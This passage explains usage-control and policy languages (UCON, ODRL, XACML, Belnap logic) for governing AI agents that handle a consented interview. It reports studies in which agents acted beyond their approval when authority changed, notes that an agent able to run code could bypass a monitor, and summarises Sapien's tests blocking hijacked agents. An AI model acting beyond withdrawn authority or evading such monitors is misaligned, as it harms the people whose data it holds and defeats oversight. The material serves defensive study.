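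Even a second check of Ana's consent can miss a withdrawal if she makes it after the check but before the email is sent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined seventeen security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products in use. In twelve, the agent did something its approval didn't cover, and in five the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro also tested five models whose instructions stated the authorisation rule. When they received timely notice that authority had changed, GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorised effects, and the other two avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have found the change by reading a record. Santos-Grueiro therefore wants the service that carries out the action to check authority as part of the same operation.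 For Chen's errand, the mail server would check Ana's consent as it sends the message.

### Approval for passing data on

If the email has gone out before Ana withdraws, Dana may want to forward the summary. Originator control requires recipients to get the source's approval before passing something on. *Originator Control in Usage Control* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) traces the rule to a marking on American intelligence documents. Under ordinary discretionary access control, the holder of a copy can often decide who else sees it. Originator control removes that choice, both for the original and for new documents that include it. The rule plainly covers a quotation from the interview, but it may not cover a summary in new words.

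Park and Sandhu propose sending the data in an encrypted container that opens only with a licence. A colleague who receives the container from Dana must get a licence from the originator or from someone the originator has authorised. The originator can let Dana license others who meet set criteria, or keep that power and have Dana issue a ticket that the colleague uses to apply for a licence. Either way, the recipient's computer needs trusted software that can disable functions such as saving and printing. Park and Sandhu concede that such software is hard to build for a machine whose owner wants to defeat it. The container also stops protecting the text once an agent has taken the text into its context.

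They define the originator as whoever is responsible for the data and decides who may receive it. Under the archive's paperwork, that would probably be the university, although the words came from Ana. To give her a say over onward sharing, the university would have to ask her before issuing licences, or the system would have to require a licence from both her and the university.

### Duties that nobody can enforce

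Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006), in *Distributed Usage Control*, sort duties by what the data provider can do about them. The provider can enforce some duties by making sure that the recipient's system never breaks them. It can only observe other duties, which means detecting a breach and responding to it. They compare this to police who can't stop drivers from running red lights but can install cameras and fine them. For the rest, the provider can get a promise from the recipient and perhaps send a reminder later.

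A data provider normally can't see whether a recipient has deleted its data. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) shows how to replace the duty to delete with one the provider can check. For example, one agency gives data to another, which must delete it within 90 days. Before releasing the data, the first agency makes the second accept a possible audit and a penalty. After 90 days, the first agency may send an auditor, and it imposes the penalty if the auditor finds the data still there. Punishment is guaranteed only if an audit follows every breach. If audits are random, compliance depends on whether the threat deters the recipient. Pretschner and colleagues mention a weaker substitute, which is evidence that the recipient ran a delete command. To protect innocent recipients, they require that breaking the substitute duty always means breaking the original one. But a recipient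 can meet the substitute duty and still break the original by running the command and keeping a second copy.

A ban on passing data on is harder still, because the provider may be unable to audit everyone who could have received it.

Whether a provider can enforce a duty depends on the mechanisms available, so the same duty can become weaker when the data moves:

| Duty | On the university's systems | At Dana's institution |
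|---|---|---|
| Credit Ben for quotations | Enforceable, by blocking drafts without a credit | Observable in published work |
| Delete after Ana withdraws | Enforceable for copies the monitor tracks | Observable in part, through audits |
| Don't pass the text on | Enforceable for messages sent through the monitor | Mostly a matter of trust |
| Don't train AI on the text | Enforceable if the text stays on those systems | Mostly a matter of trust |

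Writing the duties in a policy language such as ODRL lets Dana's computer read them but doesn't strengthen anything in the right-hand column. The university should therefore decide whether to trust Dana before the email goes out, because afterwards it has little left to withhold.

### Decisions that need the history

A monitor that looks at one call at a time can miss a breach even on the university's own systems. Chen's agent may read the interview and may also send email, and neither permission is a problem alone. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore define a policy as a function of four things:

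π(A, P, s*, Σ)

A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share. The function returns the probability that the action would break the policy. For the staff-only rule, it could return 1 if s* sends a message outside the university and P includes a reading of the interview but no approval from the archive, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses neither P nor Σ, so it must either forbid outside email altogether or allow it even after the agent has read the interview.

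The shared record matters when agents work together. If Chen's agent reads the interview and a second agent sends the email, the second agent's own path doesn't include the reading. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar case at a bank, where an advisory agent with confidential deal data delegates a task to a trading agent. Each acts within its permissions, but together they breach the barrier between the two departments.

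UCON-ABC can express some of this, because changing attributes can store history. The monitor could set an attribute when the agent reads the interview and check it before any outside email. Kaptein and colleagues recommend storing a few values instead of the whole path, which takes fewer resources, but someone must decide in advance which facts to keep. The rule is also crude. An agent that read the interview in the morning couldn't email an outside colleague about lunch in the afternoon, because the order of calls doesn't show whether the message contains anything Ana said. A label on the text would be more precise.

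*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies over sequences of tool calls, whereas Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. In one example, a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. A policy that only lists permitted tools has to include the payment tool, so a hijacked agent could pay anyone any amount. Sapien's policy requires the agent to read the transactions first, then permits payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in them.

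Tiffany and colleagues tested whether the policy would block attacks even if an attacker fully controlled the agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, Sapien blocked 93–95% of 949 attacks, while a list of permitted tools blocked 83–87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, Sapien with Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 65% of 212 attacks, and the list blocked 32%. Agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy.

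These results support using the history, but Sapien protects the user's intentions, not those of the people in the data. It writes its policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, and excludes other text so that an attacker can't influence the rules. If Chen asks the agent to email the interview to Dana, Sapien's policy should permit exactly that. Ana's terms would have to come from a separate policy supplied by the archive.

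Any such policy also depends on a trustworthy record of where data came from, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats as a prerequisite for enforcement. If the monitor has no record that a file called "notes" came from the interview, it will let the agent send the file.

### The trusted monitor and its rules

Continuous checking suits agents because permissions can lapse during a long session. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. UCON covers whether a use may continue, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends it to cover how much freedom the agent should still have. Under that approach, Chen's agent could lose the power to send email when Ana withdraws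 consent but keep the power to delete its notes.

All this assumes a monitor that the agent can't avoid. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to run code might contact a service directly and bypass the checks, so the university would have to confine the agent as well as write rules for it. The monitor also needs correct attributes. If Ana's withdrawal is still in an archivist's inbox, the consent attribute is out of date and the monitor will enforce the wrong decision. Park and Sandhu leave the supply of trusted attributes to later work. Timing also causes problems, for example when two agents ask for the last quotation at the same moment. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies such concurrency, along with continuous control and obligations, as a reason these systems' behaviour is hard to specify precisely.

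Park and Sandhu recognise that several people might have claims on the same data. They distinguish consumers, who use the data, from providers and "identifiees", the people it identifies. They criticise a medical records system in which the doctor alone decided who could see a record, and argue that the patient should hold the right to consent. But their core model covers only the consumer's use, and they leave control by several parties for later. The model also omits duties that don't affect the current request, so it doesn't cover the university's duty to keep the file for seven years.

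This gap matters for Dana's email, which Ana's terms allow and the university's forbid. In Park and Sandhu's notation, each rule is a necessary requirement, so if the university enters both sets of terms, Dana must satisfy both and gets nothing. Pretschner and colleagues use what they call a simplistic method, which permits a request if at least one rule applies, so Ana's rule is enough for Dana to get the summary.

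## How are permissions written so that they travel with the data?

The university's monitor applies only the rules that someone entered into it, and those rules stay behind when a copy of the interview leaves. A sticky policy is a set of terms attached to data so that the two move together. In 2003, Marco Casassa Mont, Siani Pearson and Pete Bramhall of Hewlett-Packard described a version that uses encryption. The sender encrypts the data using the terms themselves, and a trusted authority releases the key only to a recipient that satisfies them. If the recipient alters the terms, the key no longer works.

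After decryption, the recipient's software has to recognise the terms, apply them and attach them to each new copy. Software that can't read the policy format will probably ignore it, and anyone can paste the text into a message without its terms. A sticky policy therefore helps recipients who want to follow Ana's wishes, but it can't force the others to.

The terms can also outlast their purpose. Zhao and Zhao (2024), in *Perennial Semantic Data Terms of Use for Decentralized Web*, point out that a sticky policy stays the same however the data is processed. If Dana counts how many of forty interviews mention migration, her total would still carry Ben's demand for credit. Zhao and Zhao instead have the data's owner write one policy and the application's developer write another. A program then checks whether the application may use the data, which duties it triggers and what terms its output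 should carry. Restrictions can depend on what the data contains. In their example, a shopper's demand for bank-level security applies only while the data includes her payment details. Ana's ban on disclosing her name could likewise lapse for an output that no longer identifies her, though somebody would have to establish that the output doesn't identify her.

### The parts of an ODRL policy

Terms can travel only if the recipient's software can read them. The usual language for this is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines these parts:

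| Part | Meaning | Interview case |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The resource, or collection of resources, that a rule concerns | The interview file |
| Party | A person, group, organisation or agent with a role in a rule | Ana, who issues a rule, or Dana, who receives one |
| Action | An operation on an asset | Quoting |
| Permission | Allows an action if all its constraints hold and all its duties are fulfilled | Staff may read |
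| Prohibition | Disallows an action if all its constraints hold | No AI training |
| Duty | An action that a party must perform | Crediting Ben |
| Constraint | A comparison that limits a rule, made of a left operand, an operator and a right operand | Purpose / is a / research |

In ODRL, the assigner issues a rule and the assignee receives it. A duty can attach to a permission or to the policy as a whole. A duty attached to the whole policy is called an obligation, and it applies whether or not anyone wants to use the asset.

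Here are the three stakeholders' terms in simplified form, assuming the seven years end on 1 January 2033. Real ODRL policies usually use the JSON-LD data format and identify parties and assets by web addresses.

```
ANA'S POLICY              target: interview
permission   use
  constraint   purpose isA research
  constraint   recipient isAnyOf {university, partners}
prohibition  disclose-name
obligation   delete       assignee: university
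  constraint   consent eq withdrawn
```

```
BEN'S POLICY              target: interview
permission   quote
  duty         attribute  attributedParty: Ben
prohibition  train-AI
```

```
THE UNIVERSITY'S POLICY   target: interview
permission   read         assignee: staff
prohibition  distribute
  constraint   recipient isNoneOf {staff}
permission   cite
  duty         name-interviewee
prohibition  delete
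  constraint   dateTime lt 2033-01-01
```

Some of these words, including "delete", "distribute", "attribute" and "purpose", are common terms in W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*. The vocabulary has no action for training an AI model, so the university would have to define "train-AI" in a profile, a community's own extension of the vocabulary. The university would also have to define "disclose-name", "quote", "cite", "name-interviewee" and "consent". Dana's software can act on those words only if it supports the same profile.

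In ODRL, the seven-year rule is better written as a prohibition on deleting the file before a certain date than as a duty to keep it. ODRL treats a duty as fulfilled once someone has performed the action, so an archivist who kept the file on the first day would already have complied.

Once the terms are in this form, a program can find the clash over Dana's email. In ODRL's hierarchy of actions, distributing is a kind of use, so Ana's permission to use the interview covers sending it to a partner institution, which the university's policy prohibits. A policy can state whether permissions or prohibitions prevail, but that doesn't resolve the clash between Ana's obligation to delete and the university's prohibition on deleting.

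### The same words, different decisions

Two programs can read the same policy and reach different decisions. Pucella and Weissman, in *A Formal Foundation for ODRL* (2006), give the example of an agreement that permits Bob to use Printer One or permits him to use Printer Two. Alice, who owns both printers, may think the choice is hers, while Bob thinks it is his. The ODRL specification was written in ordinary English and didn't settle the matter. When Pucella and Weissman asked its editor such questions, he couldn't answer all of them because some raised points nobody had considered.

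They proposed translating part of the language into logic to give it a formal semantics, an exact mathematical account of what each expression means. They proved that deciding whether a permission follows from a set of ODRL statements is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. At least part of the difficulty came from one poorly defined construct, and the problem became manageable without it.

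They were working with an older version of ODRL, but version 2.2 also lacks an official formal semantics. W3C's community group was still drafting one in February 2026. Meanwhile, the implementation defines what a policy means, as Hochstenbach, Esteves and Verborgh put it in *Automated Policy Negotiation* (2025). For example, Ben said nothing about summaries, so one program may block the summary and another may allow it.

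### Policies as database queries

Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, give policies an exact meaning by treating them as queries over a "state of the world", which is a table of events. Chen's errand might produce this one:

| Time | Actor | Action | Purpose | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chen's agent | read | research | university |
| 2 | Chen's agent | distribute | research | Dana's institution |

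A rule matches an event if the event meets all the rule's conditions. The events violate a policy in any of three cases:

- an event matches none of the permissions
- an event matches a prohibition
- an obligation has no matching event

Leaving Ana's obligation aside for now, both events match her permission, so neither violates her policy. The second event, the email, violates the university's policy because it matches the prohibition on distributing the interview. An ordinary database can run these checks, but the results depend on what was recorded. A blank field makes any condition on it false, so if nobody had recorded the purpose, both events would have violated Ana's policy.

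Under these definitions, anything that no rule permits is prohibited, so Ben's silence blocks the summary. Salas and colleagues chose this default because data sharing calls for caution, and they show how to reverse it by adding a universal permission.

Their treatment of obligations fits the interview less well. Taken literally, it means an obligation is violated until an event meets all its conditions. Ana's policy requires deletion if she withdraws, so the university would be in breach from the first day because nobody has deleted anything, even though she hasn't withdrawn. The natural reading is that the obligation applies only after she withdraws. Experts also disagree on other points. Salas and colleagues count an obligation as fulfilled when one of the people it binds performs it, whereas an earlier formalisation by Bonatti, Fornara and Harth requires all of them to do so. W3C's text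 extends a prohibition on a broad action to the narrower actions it includes, but Salas and colleagues call that inference debatable.

Queries also make it possible to compare two policies before anyone shares data. Policy p is contained in policy p′, written

p ⊑ p′

if every state of the world that satisfies p also satisfies p′. Suppose Chen's request is itself a policy, r. If r ⊑ p, where p is Ana's policy, then whatever Chen does within the request will also satisfy Ana. A request for research use at the university alone is narrower than her permission, so that part passes. The request must also accept each of her obligations, including deletion. If r isn't contained in p, Salas and colleagues call the result an asymmetric conflict. They call any difference in meaning between two policies a symmetric conflict, which suits a negotiation in which neither side will compromise. Chen needs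 only the asymmetric test, because asking for less than Ana allows does no harm.

Salas and colleagues also offer a simpler way to compare policies, which first removes any part of an obligation that a prohibition forbids, treating that part as redundant. If the three policies were merged, this step would remove the university's obligation to delete the file before 2033. That would hide the conflict with the seven-year rule by deciding it against Ana.

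Comparison is also difficult because people can write the same terms in many ways. A film service could charge adults ten euros and children five in one complicated rule or in two simple ones. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) describes a way to rewrite policies into a standard form made of small, separate permissions, so that comparing them only requires checking for identical rules. The rewritten policy can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. The method also doesn't support constraints that use sets or classes, so it can't handle Ana's permission, which limits the purpose to a class and the recipients to a set.

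### Conflict, Compatible and Unknown

Constraints on purposes and places are hard to compare because their meaning depends on facts outside the policy. A program can't apply "part of Germany" without data on which places are in Germany. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) treats each constraint as the set of concepts that satisfy it, according to a knowledge base that records how concepts relate. The verdict on two constraints is Compatible if their sets share at least one member and Conflict if they share none. If the knowledge base lacks a concept that a constraint names, the program can't work out the set and the verdict is usually Unknown.

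Suppose an archive permits use in Germany and an agent asks to use a file in Bavaria. GeoNames, a geographical database, has Bavaria as a part of Germany, so the comparison is

{Germany, Bavaria, …} ∩ {Bavaria} = {Bavaria}

and the verdict is Compatible. If the archive has only a list of countries, Bavaria isn't on it and the verdict is Unknown. The table adds two other requests against the same permission.

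| Requested place | With a place hierarchy | With a list of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | Compatible | Unknown |
| France | Conflict | Conflict |
| Anywhere in Europe | Compatible | Unknown |

The last row shows why an agent can't treat Compatible as permission. The request for Europe overlaps with the permission for Germany, but it also includes France, which the archive hasn't allowed. The agent has to check that the whole request falls within the permission, and Mustafa and colleagues define a separate test for this.

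When one of the rules is a prohibition, a Compatible result can mean that the rules conflict. Ana's permission covers recipients at partner institutions, and the university's prohibition covers everyone outside its staff. Dana belongs to both groups, so the constraints are Compatible, and the two rules contradict each other when applied to her.

An Unknown verdict means the agent should look for more information, such as a better list of places. New facts about concepts already in the knowledge base can change Unknown to either of the other verdicts, but they can't reverse a definite verdict. If nobody has found the missing fact by the time the agent acts, Mustafa and colleagues' system refuses the request. They tested the method on 154 problems, and two automated reasoning programs agreed on every verdict.

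### The 256-problem benchmark

For numerical constraints, the sets become intervals. ODRL's term "absoluteSize" can refer to width, height or depth, but a constraint doesn't specify which. *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) extends ODRL by giving each dimension its own term, so that a policy on three dimensions describes a box.

In the paper's example, the Bavarian State Library offers a 3D scan of a manuscript at a width of up to 1920, a height of up to 1080 and a depth of up to 50. The French National Library asks for a width of 2400 and a height of 800 and doesn't mention depth. The widths conflict because 2400 exceeds the limit of 1920, and the heights are compatible. The depth is Unknown because the French library might later ask for 25, which would fit, or 60, which wouldn't. The overall verdict is the worst of the three, with Conflict ranked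 worst, then Unknown, then Compatible, so the request fails.

The benchmark has 256 problems of this kind. Each contains policy constraints and a statement of the expected result. The team translated both into formats that automated reasoning programs accept.

| What the problems test | Number |
|---|---|
| Reading constraints as intervals and boxes | 76 |
| Combining constraints with "and", "or" and "exactly one" | 45 |
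| Rejecting deliberately wrong verdicts | 40 |
| Whether one box lies inside another, and how missing values could settle an Unknown | 33 |
| Detecting intervals that don't overlap, including ones that touch at an endpoint | 32 |
| Whether any value can satisfy a set of constraints | 20 |
| Permitting or denying actual requests | 10 |

The programs E and Vampire returned the expected result on all 256 problems. Z3 and cvc5 did so on the 253 that the team could express in their format. The whole set took 10.7 seconds of computing time, and no problem took more than two seconds.

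The checks are fast enough to run while an agent waits. However, the benchmark problems are instances of theorems that Mustafa and colleagues had already proved by hand, so the perfect score mainly confirms that they encoded their theory correctly. It doesn't measure how well the method handles terms that real archives write. The benchmark also leaves out purposes and named places, which need outside knowledge and are more common in consent forms than the depth of a scan.

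*Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to time limits. Its method finds conflicts that a check of each term alone would miss. For example, if an offer specifies thirty days of actual use and a request allows ten days from start to finish, each term can be met alone, but not both together. The method excludes durations in months or years because these vary in length. The university's seven-year rule would therefore need to be written as a fixed end date, as in the policy above, or as a number of days.

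### Consent codes and dataset descriptions

Some fields have agreed on a short list of terms instead of letting every archive define its own. The Data Use Ontology (DUO), from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, provides standard codes for the consent terms on biomedical data, such as "general research use" or "disease specific research". Further codes narrow these, for example to non-commercial use. The FAIR Cookbook's *Declaring data permitted uses* describes how large genetic archives in the United States and Europe encode such terms and how to write equivalents in ODRL.

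If Ana's interview were part of a medical study, an archivist could code most of her permission as general research use at approved institutions. The code wouldn't identify those institutions or determine whether Chen's project counts as research. DUO also has no code for what should happen to existing copies when she withdraws. A committee often decides who gets access to such data and uses the codes to help sort requests.

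Croissant, a format from the engineering consortium MLCommons for describing datasets, applies such codes to machine-learning datasets. Version 1.1 came out in January 2026. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) lets a publisher attach conditions to all or part of a dataset, using either DUO codes or, for more complex terms, an ODRL policy. In its announcement, MLCommons (2026) describes the DUO tags as making consent restrictions "machine-discoverable". The term is fair because an agent can find the restriction but still has to work out whether its task complies.

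Such terms are easy to get wrong, and the specification's own example has three errors. According to the text, the policy allows general research for non-commercial purposes, but the code below it has the DUO term for health, medical or biomedical use. The non-commercial constraint lacks a left operand, so a program has nothing to compare with the value. The policy also doesn't name an assigner, although ODRL requires one for an offer of this type. If the interview's policy had the same omission, Dana's software couldn't tell Ana's terms from the university's.

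Use conditions are optional in Croissant. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, expects AI agents to check DUO and ODRL terms automatically. It counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on the Hugging Face repository alone, but that count includes descriptions without any use conditions.

### How well this suits agents

Hochstenbach and colleagues want agents to rely on policy engines that always give the same answer to the same question, because language models may answer inconsistently and their reasoning is hard to inspect. Such an engine should check whether an act complies and whether policies contradict each other, and it should also answer questions about what a policy requires. For example, Chen's agent could ask what it must do before quoting the interview, learn that it must credit Ben, and plan accordingly.

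The engine needs formal terms, but Ana signed a consent form in ordinary language. Somebody has to decide whether "research" includes a company's market research, and whether "partner institutions" means only the partners on the day she signed or also any that join later. A language model can draft the translation, but if the draft is wrong, the engine will enforce the mistake every time. It would be better to translate the form once and have Ana confirm the result when she signs than to let each agent interpret it.

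Purposes are harder to verify because the engine compares the purpose in a policy with one that the requester supplies. Chen's agent can put "research" on any request, and a summary it made for research may later end up in a fundraising brochure. Even an accurate purpose may not be enough for the engine to decide. Mustafa and colleagues found that the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a standard list of purposes, places scientific research under research and development without classing it as commercial or non-commercial. Checking a request for scientific research against a permission for non-commercial use therefore gives a result of Unknown. The university could ask for the number of an approved project, which its staff can check, instead of accepting whatever purpose the agent enters.

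ODRL concentrates on what people may do with data and, as Zhao and Zhao note, has no corresponding way to describe the application requesting it. Their language lets a developer declare an application's purposes and the outside services it sends data to. Such a declaration for Chen's agent could show, before the agent opened the file, that the interview would go to a hosted model. The declaration is still only the developer's promise, and an agent that chooses its tools as it works may use a service the developer didn't list.

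Many of the items an agent handles have no machine-readable terms. Chen's emails and calendar almost certainly have none, although they may contain Ana's name. The summary also starts with none, because the ODRL policies apply to the interview file and the summary is a new file. Unless the agent or the university's monitor attaches terms to the summary, Dana will receive it with no sign that Ana, Ben and the university had set conditions on its source.

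## How can several policies yield one decision?

Three policies apply when Chen's agent asks to email the summary to Dana. Ana's policy permits the email, Ben's doesn't mention summaries, and the university's prohibits sending the interview to anyone outside the staff. The mail server either sends the message or doesn't, so the system needs a rule that combines the three policies' results into one decision. Several reasonable rules exist, and they lead to different decisions about this email.

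### XACML's combining algorithms

The best-known rules for combining policies are in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), the current standard for a language that organisations use to write access policies computers can evaluate. An XACML policy returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (when none of its rules covers the request) or Indeterminate (when an error prevents an answer). Whoever groups several policies also chooses a combining algorithm, which produces one result from all of theirs.

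The standard describes the algorithms in English prose, which Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, turned into exact definitions. Leaving errors aside for now, the four main algorithms work like this:

- Deny-overrides returns Deny if any policy does. Otherwise it returns Permit if any policy does.
- Permit-overrides returns Permit if any policy does. Otherwise it returns Deny if any policy does.
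- First-applicable goes through the policies in a fixed order and returns the first result that isn't NotApplicable.
- Only-one-applicable returns the result of the one policy that covers the request. If more than one covers it, the result is Indeterminate.

| Algorithm | Ana permits, Ben is silent, the university prohibits | Ana permits, the others are silent | All three are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
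| Deny-overrides | Deny | Permit | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable, Ana listed first | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable, university listed first | Deny | Permit | NotApplicable |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Permit | NotApplicable |

The algorithms differ only where two stakeholders contradict each other. Under first-applicable, the order of the list ranks the stakeholders, so an archivist who sorts the policies by date or name may decide who wins without realising it. Only-one-applicable detects the contradiction but reports it as an error. It suits organisations where each department has its own files and two policies should never cover the same file. It counts a policy as applicable based on the policy's target, the part that defines which requests the policy covers. Ben's policy is therefore not counted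 only if its target is quotation and AI training, not the whole interview.

If none of the three policies covers the request, every algorithm in the table returns NotApplicable and leaves the decision to the enforcement point. XACML has two further algorithms, with easily misread names, that always return Permit or Deny. OASIS describes deny-unless-permit as similar to permit-overrides because a single Permit is enough, so it would allow Dana's email. Permit-unless-deny would block the email, but it would also allow anything that no policy mentions. To let the agent act only if at least one policy permits the act and none prohibits it, an archive can nest the algorithms, first combining the three policies by deny-overrides and then applying deny-unless-permit to the result.

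OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) is a committee draft of the language's next version, dated 18 February. It turns XACML into the XML format for ACAL, OASIS's draft core language, and keeps the same four possible results. OASIS gives deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable as examples of ACAL's standard algorithms but doesn't mention only-one-applicable, so anyone planning to use it would first need to check the draft's full list.

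### Belnap's four values

XACML's algorithms detect and resolve a contradiction in the same step. Separating the two steps requires a value that means "these policies contradict each other". The philosopher Nuel Belnap included such a value in a logic he developed in the 1970s for computers that receive information from several sources, where the information may be missing or inconsistent. Applied to permissions, the logic's four values are permit, deny, silence and conflict. *History-sensitive versus future-sensitive approaches to security in distributed systems* (Hernandez and Nielson, 2010) uses this logic to combine the policies of separate machines, each with its own security aims.

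Belnap arranges the values in two ways:

```
truth ordering:      deny     <  silence, conflict  <  permit
knowledge ordering:  silence  <  permit, deny       <  conflict
```

The truth ordering ranks deny lowest and permit highest, with silence and conflict in between and neither above the other. The knowledge ordering ranks the same four outcomes by how much information they contain. Silence contains none, permit and deny contain equal amounts, and conflict contains too much to act on.

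Each ordering has two operators. One goes down, to the highest value that is no higher than any of the inputs, and the other goes up, to the lowest value that is no lower than any of them. Applied to the interview, the four operators give four different results:

| Operator | Direction | Permit, silence and deny combined |
|---|---|---|
| ∧ | Down the truth ordering | Deny |
| ∨ | Up the truth ordering | Permit |
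| ⊗ | Down the knowledge ordering | Silence |
| ⊕ | Up the knowledge ordering | Conflict |

Of these, ⊕ is the most useful for several stakeholders because it collects what everyone has said and keeps any contradiction visible. ∧ doesn't work as deny-overrides because it combines permit and silence into silence, so Ben's silence would cancel Ana's permission even if the university had no objection. Crampton and Williams (2017), in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*, prefer the knowledge ordering for a similar reason. In access control, permit and deny are definite answers with no natural ranking between them, and a policy should return silence when it doesn't apply.

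Policy languages add operators that clear up whatever ⊕ leaves unresolved. The overwriting operator, written p[y ↦ z], replaces the value y with z and leaves other values alone. The priority operator, written p > q, returns p unless p is silence, in which case it returns q. With these, the archive's cautious rule becomes

((Ana ⊕ Ben ⊕ university)[conflict ↦ deny]) > deny

For Dana's email, ⊕ gives conflict, and the overwriting operator changes it to deny. If the university dropped its prohibition and said nothing, the result would be permit. If all three were silent, the last part of the expression would give deny. The archive could change either "deny" in the expression without changing the other.

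### Why silence and conflict need different responses

If Ben hasn't said whether a use is allowed, the archive can ask him or apply a default. The default is a single rule for every interview that either allows or forbids whatever a creator hasn't mentioned. A conflict between Ana and the university requires a decision about precedence, meaning whose policy prevails on this question, and more information from Ben won't resolve it.

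A system with only three values can lose the difference between conflict and silence. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (Crampton and Morisset, 2012) lists a unanimity operator that returns a definite answer only if both policies give the same one. It returns "neither" both when one policy permits and the other denies and when both are silent. Suppose the archive lets the agent go ahead when the result is "neither", on the grounds that nobody has objected. That default is defensible when both policies are silent, but the agent would also get "neither" for Dana's email and would send it despite an explicit prohibition.

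The opposite default, blocking the email, is safer but could still waste people's time. If the agent reports only "no decision available", Chen has no reason to contact the university instead of Ben. Reporting the conflict between Ana's permission and the staff-only rule would direct Chen to the person who can grant an exception.

### Is an error a conflict?

Researchers disagree about whether XACML's Indeterminate can serve as its missing conflict value. Glenn Bruns and Michael Huth, who based the policy language PBel on Belnap's logic, suggested translating Indeterminate as conflict. Ramli and colleagues object that the two differ. XACML 3.0 records whether a failed policy could have returned only Deny, only Permit, or either. If a rule that could only have permitted something fails, there is no evidence of a denial, so calling the result a conflict claims too much, while treating it as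 silence ignores that the rule might have applied.

They test the translation on two policies combined by permit-overrides. One has failed but could only have returned Permit, and the other returns Deny. Under XACML 3.0 the result should be Indeterminate, because it would have been Permit if the failed policy had applied and Deny if it hadn't. By their calculation, PBel returns deny, and another system, the D-algebra of Ni, Bertino and Lobo, returns a conflict.

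Part of this criticism depends on a formula that looks wrong. Ramli and colleagues quote PBel's version of permit-overrides as (p ⊕ q)[conflict ↦ deny], which would resolve a plain contradiction between Permit and Deny as deny, the result that deny-overrides should give. With "permit" in place of "deny" in the formula, their simpler counterexample, a permit combined with an error, gives the correct answer. Their harder example still fails, and the failure is more worrying because the corrected formula returns permit. If Ana's policy failed because the server holding her consent was down, the system would release her interview as a result.

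Crampton and Williams criticize XACML for using Indeterminate both for errors and, under only-one-applicable, for requests that two policies cover without any error. They use a separate value for conflicts that arise in normal evaluation and handle errors by other means. This seems the better design for an agent, which should respond to an error by retrying the lookup. It would be pointless to ask the university's director to settle a conflict with Ana when the problem is that a server is down.

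Ramli and colleagues also write XACML's results as pairs of numbers, which show what happens to the conflict. The first number represents the evidence for Deny and the second the evidence for Permit. A 1 means the policy returned that answer, ½ means it might have returned it if no error had occurred, and 0 means neither.

| Source | Result | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Permit | [0, 1] |
| Ben | NotApplicable | [0, 0] |
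| University | Deny | [1, 0] |
| Largest value in each position | – | [1, 1] |

The last row shows the contradiction, [1, 1]. Deny-overrides converts it into [1, 0], which is Deny, and permit-overrides converts it into [0, 1], which is Permit. If the university's policy had failed instead, its pair would be [½, 0] and the largest values would be [½, 1]. Deny-overrides converts that into [½, ½], an Indeterminate that could be either Deny or Permit.

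XACML can never return [1, 1]. Ramli and colleagues propose an extension with a conflict value, which they think could be a useful sign of badly designed policies. Within a single company, a contradiction often is a design error, but Ana's and the university's policies conflict because they want different things. Keeping the [1, 1] in a log would show that the university's refusal had overridden Ana's permission.

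### Writing a rule for one archive

The archive may want a rule that no standard algorithm supplies, such as refusing whenever Ana refuses but referring the matter to its director when Ana permits something the university's house rule forbids. XACML lets users define their own combining algorithms for such cases. Crampton and Williams warn that users may have to keep adding algorithms indefinitely, because XACML is not functionally complete, meaning that some tables of inputs and outputs cannot be built from its algorithms. Adding one more algorithm may not fill the gap, and each addition gives policy writers another chance to make a mistake.

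PBel can express any such table, but finding the right expression may take ingenuity. Crampton and Williams designed a four-valued language in which the archivist can read the expression off the table. The archivist writes one term for each row that needs an answer. The term returns that row's result when the stakeholders' answers match the row, and silence otherwise. The operator ⊕ joins the terms. For example, one term would return conflict when Ana permits and the university denies, and others would return deny whenever Ana denies. Any row the archivist leaves out returns silence. With three stakeholders and four values there are 64 rows, which is few enough for a person to check.

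### Policies as sets

Another way to combine policies is to treat each one as a set of permitted acts. Piero Bonatti, Sabrina De Capitani di Vimercati and Pierangela Samarati describe this approach in "An Algebra for Composing Access Control Policies" (2002), intended for organisations that must merge policies written by independent departments. The algebra's basic operations are union, which allows whatever either policy allows; intersection, which allows only what both allow; and subtraction, which removes the acts in one set from another. The algebra uses subtraction for exceptions, where other policy languages use explicit prohibitions.

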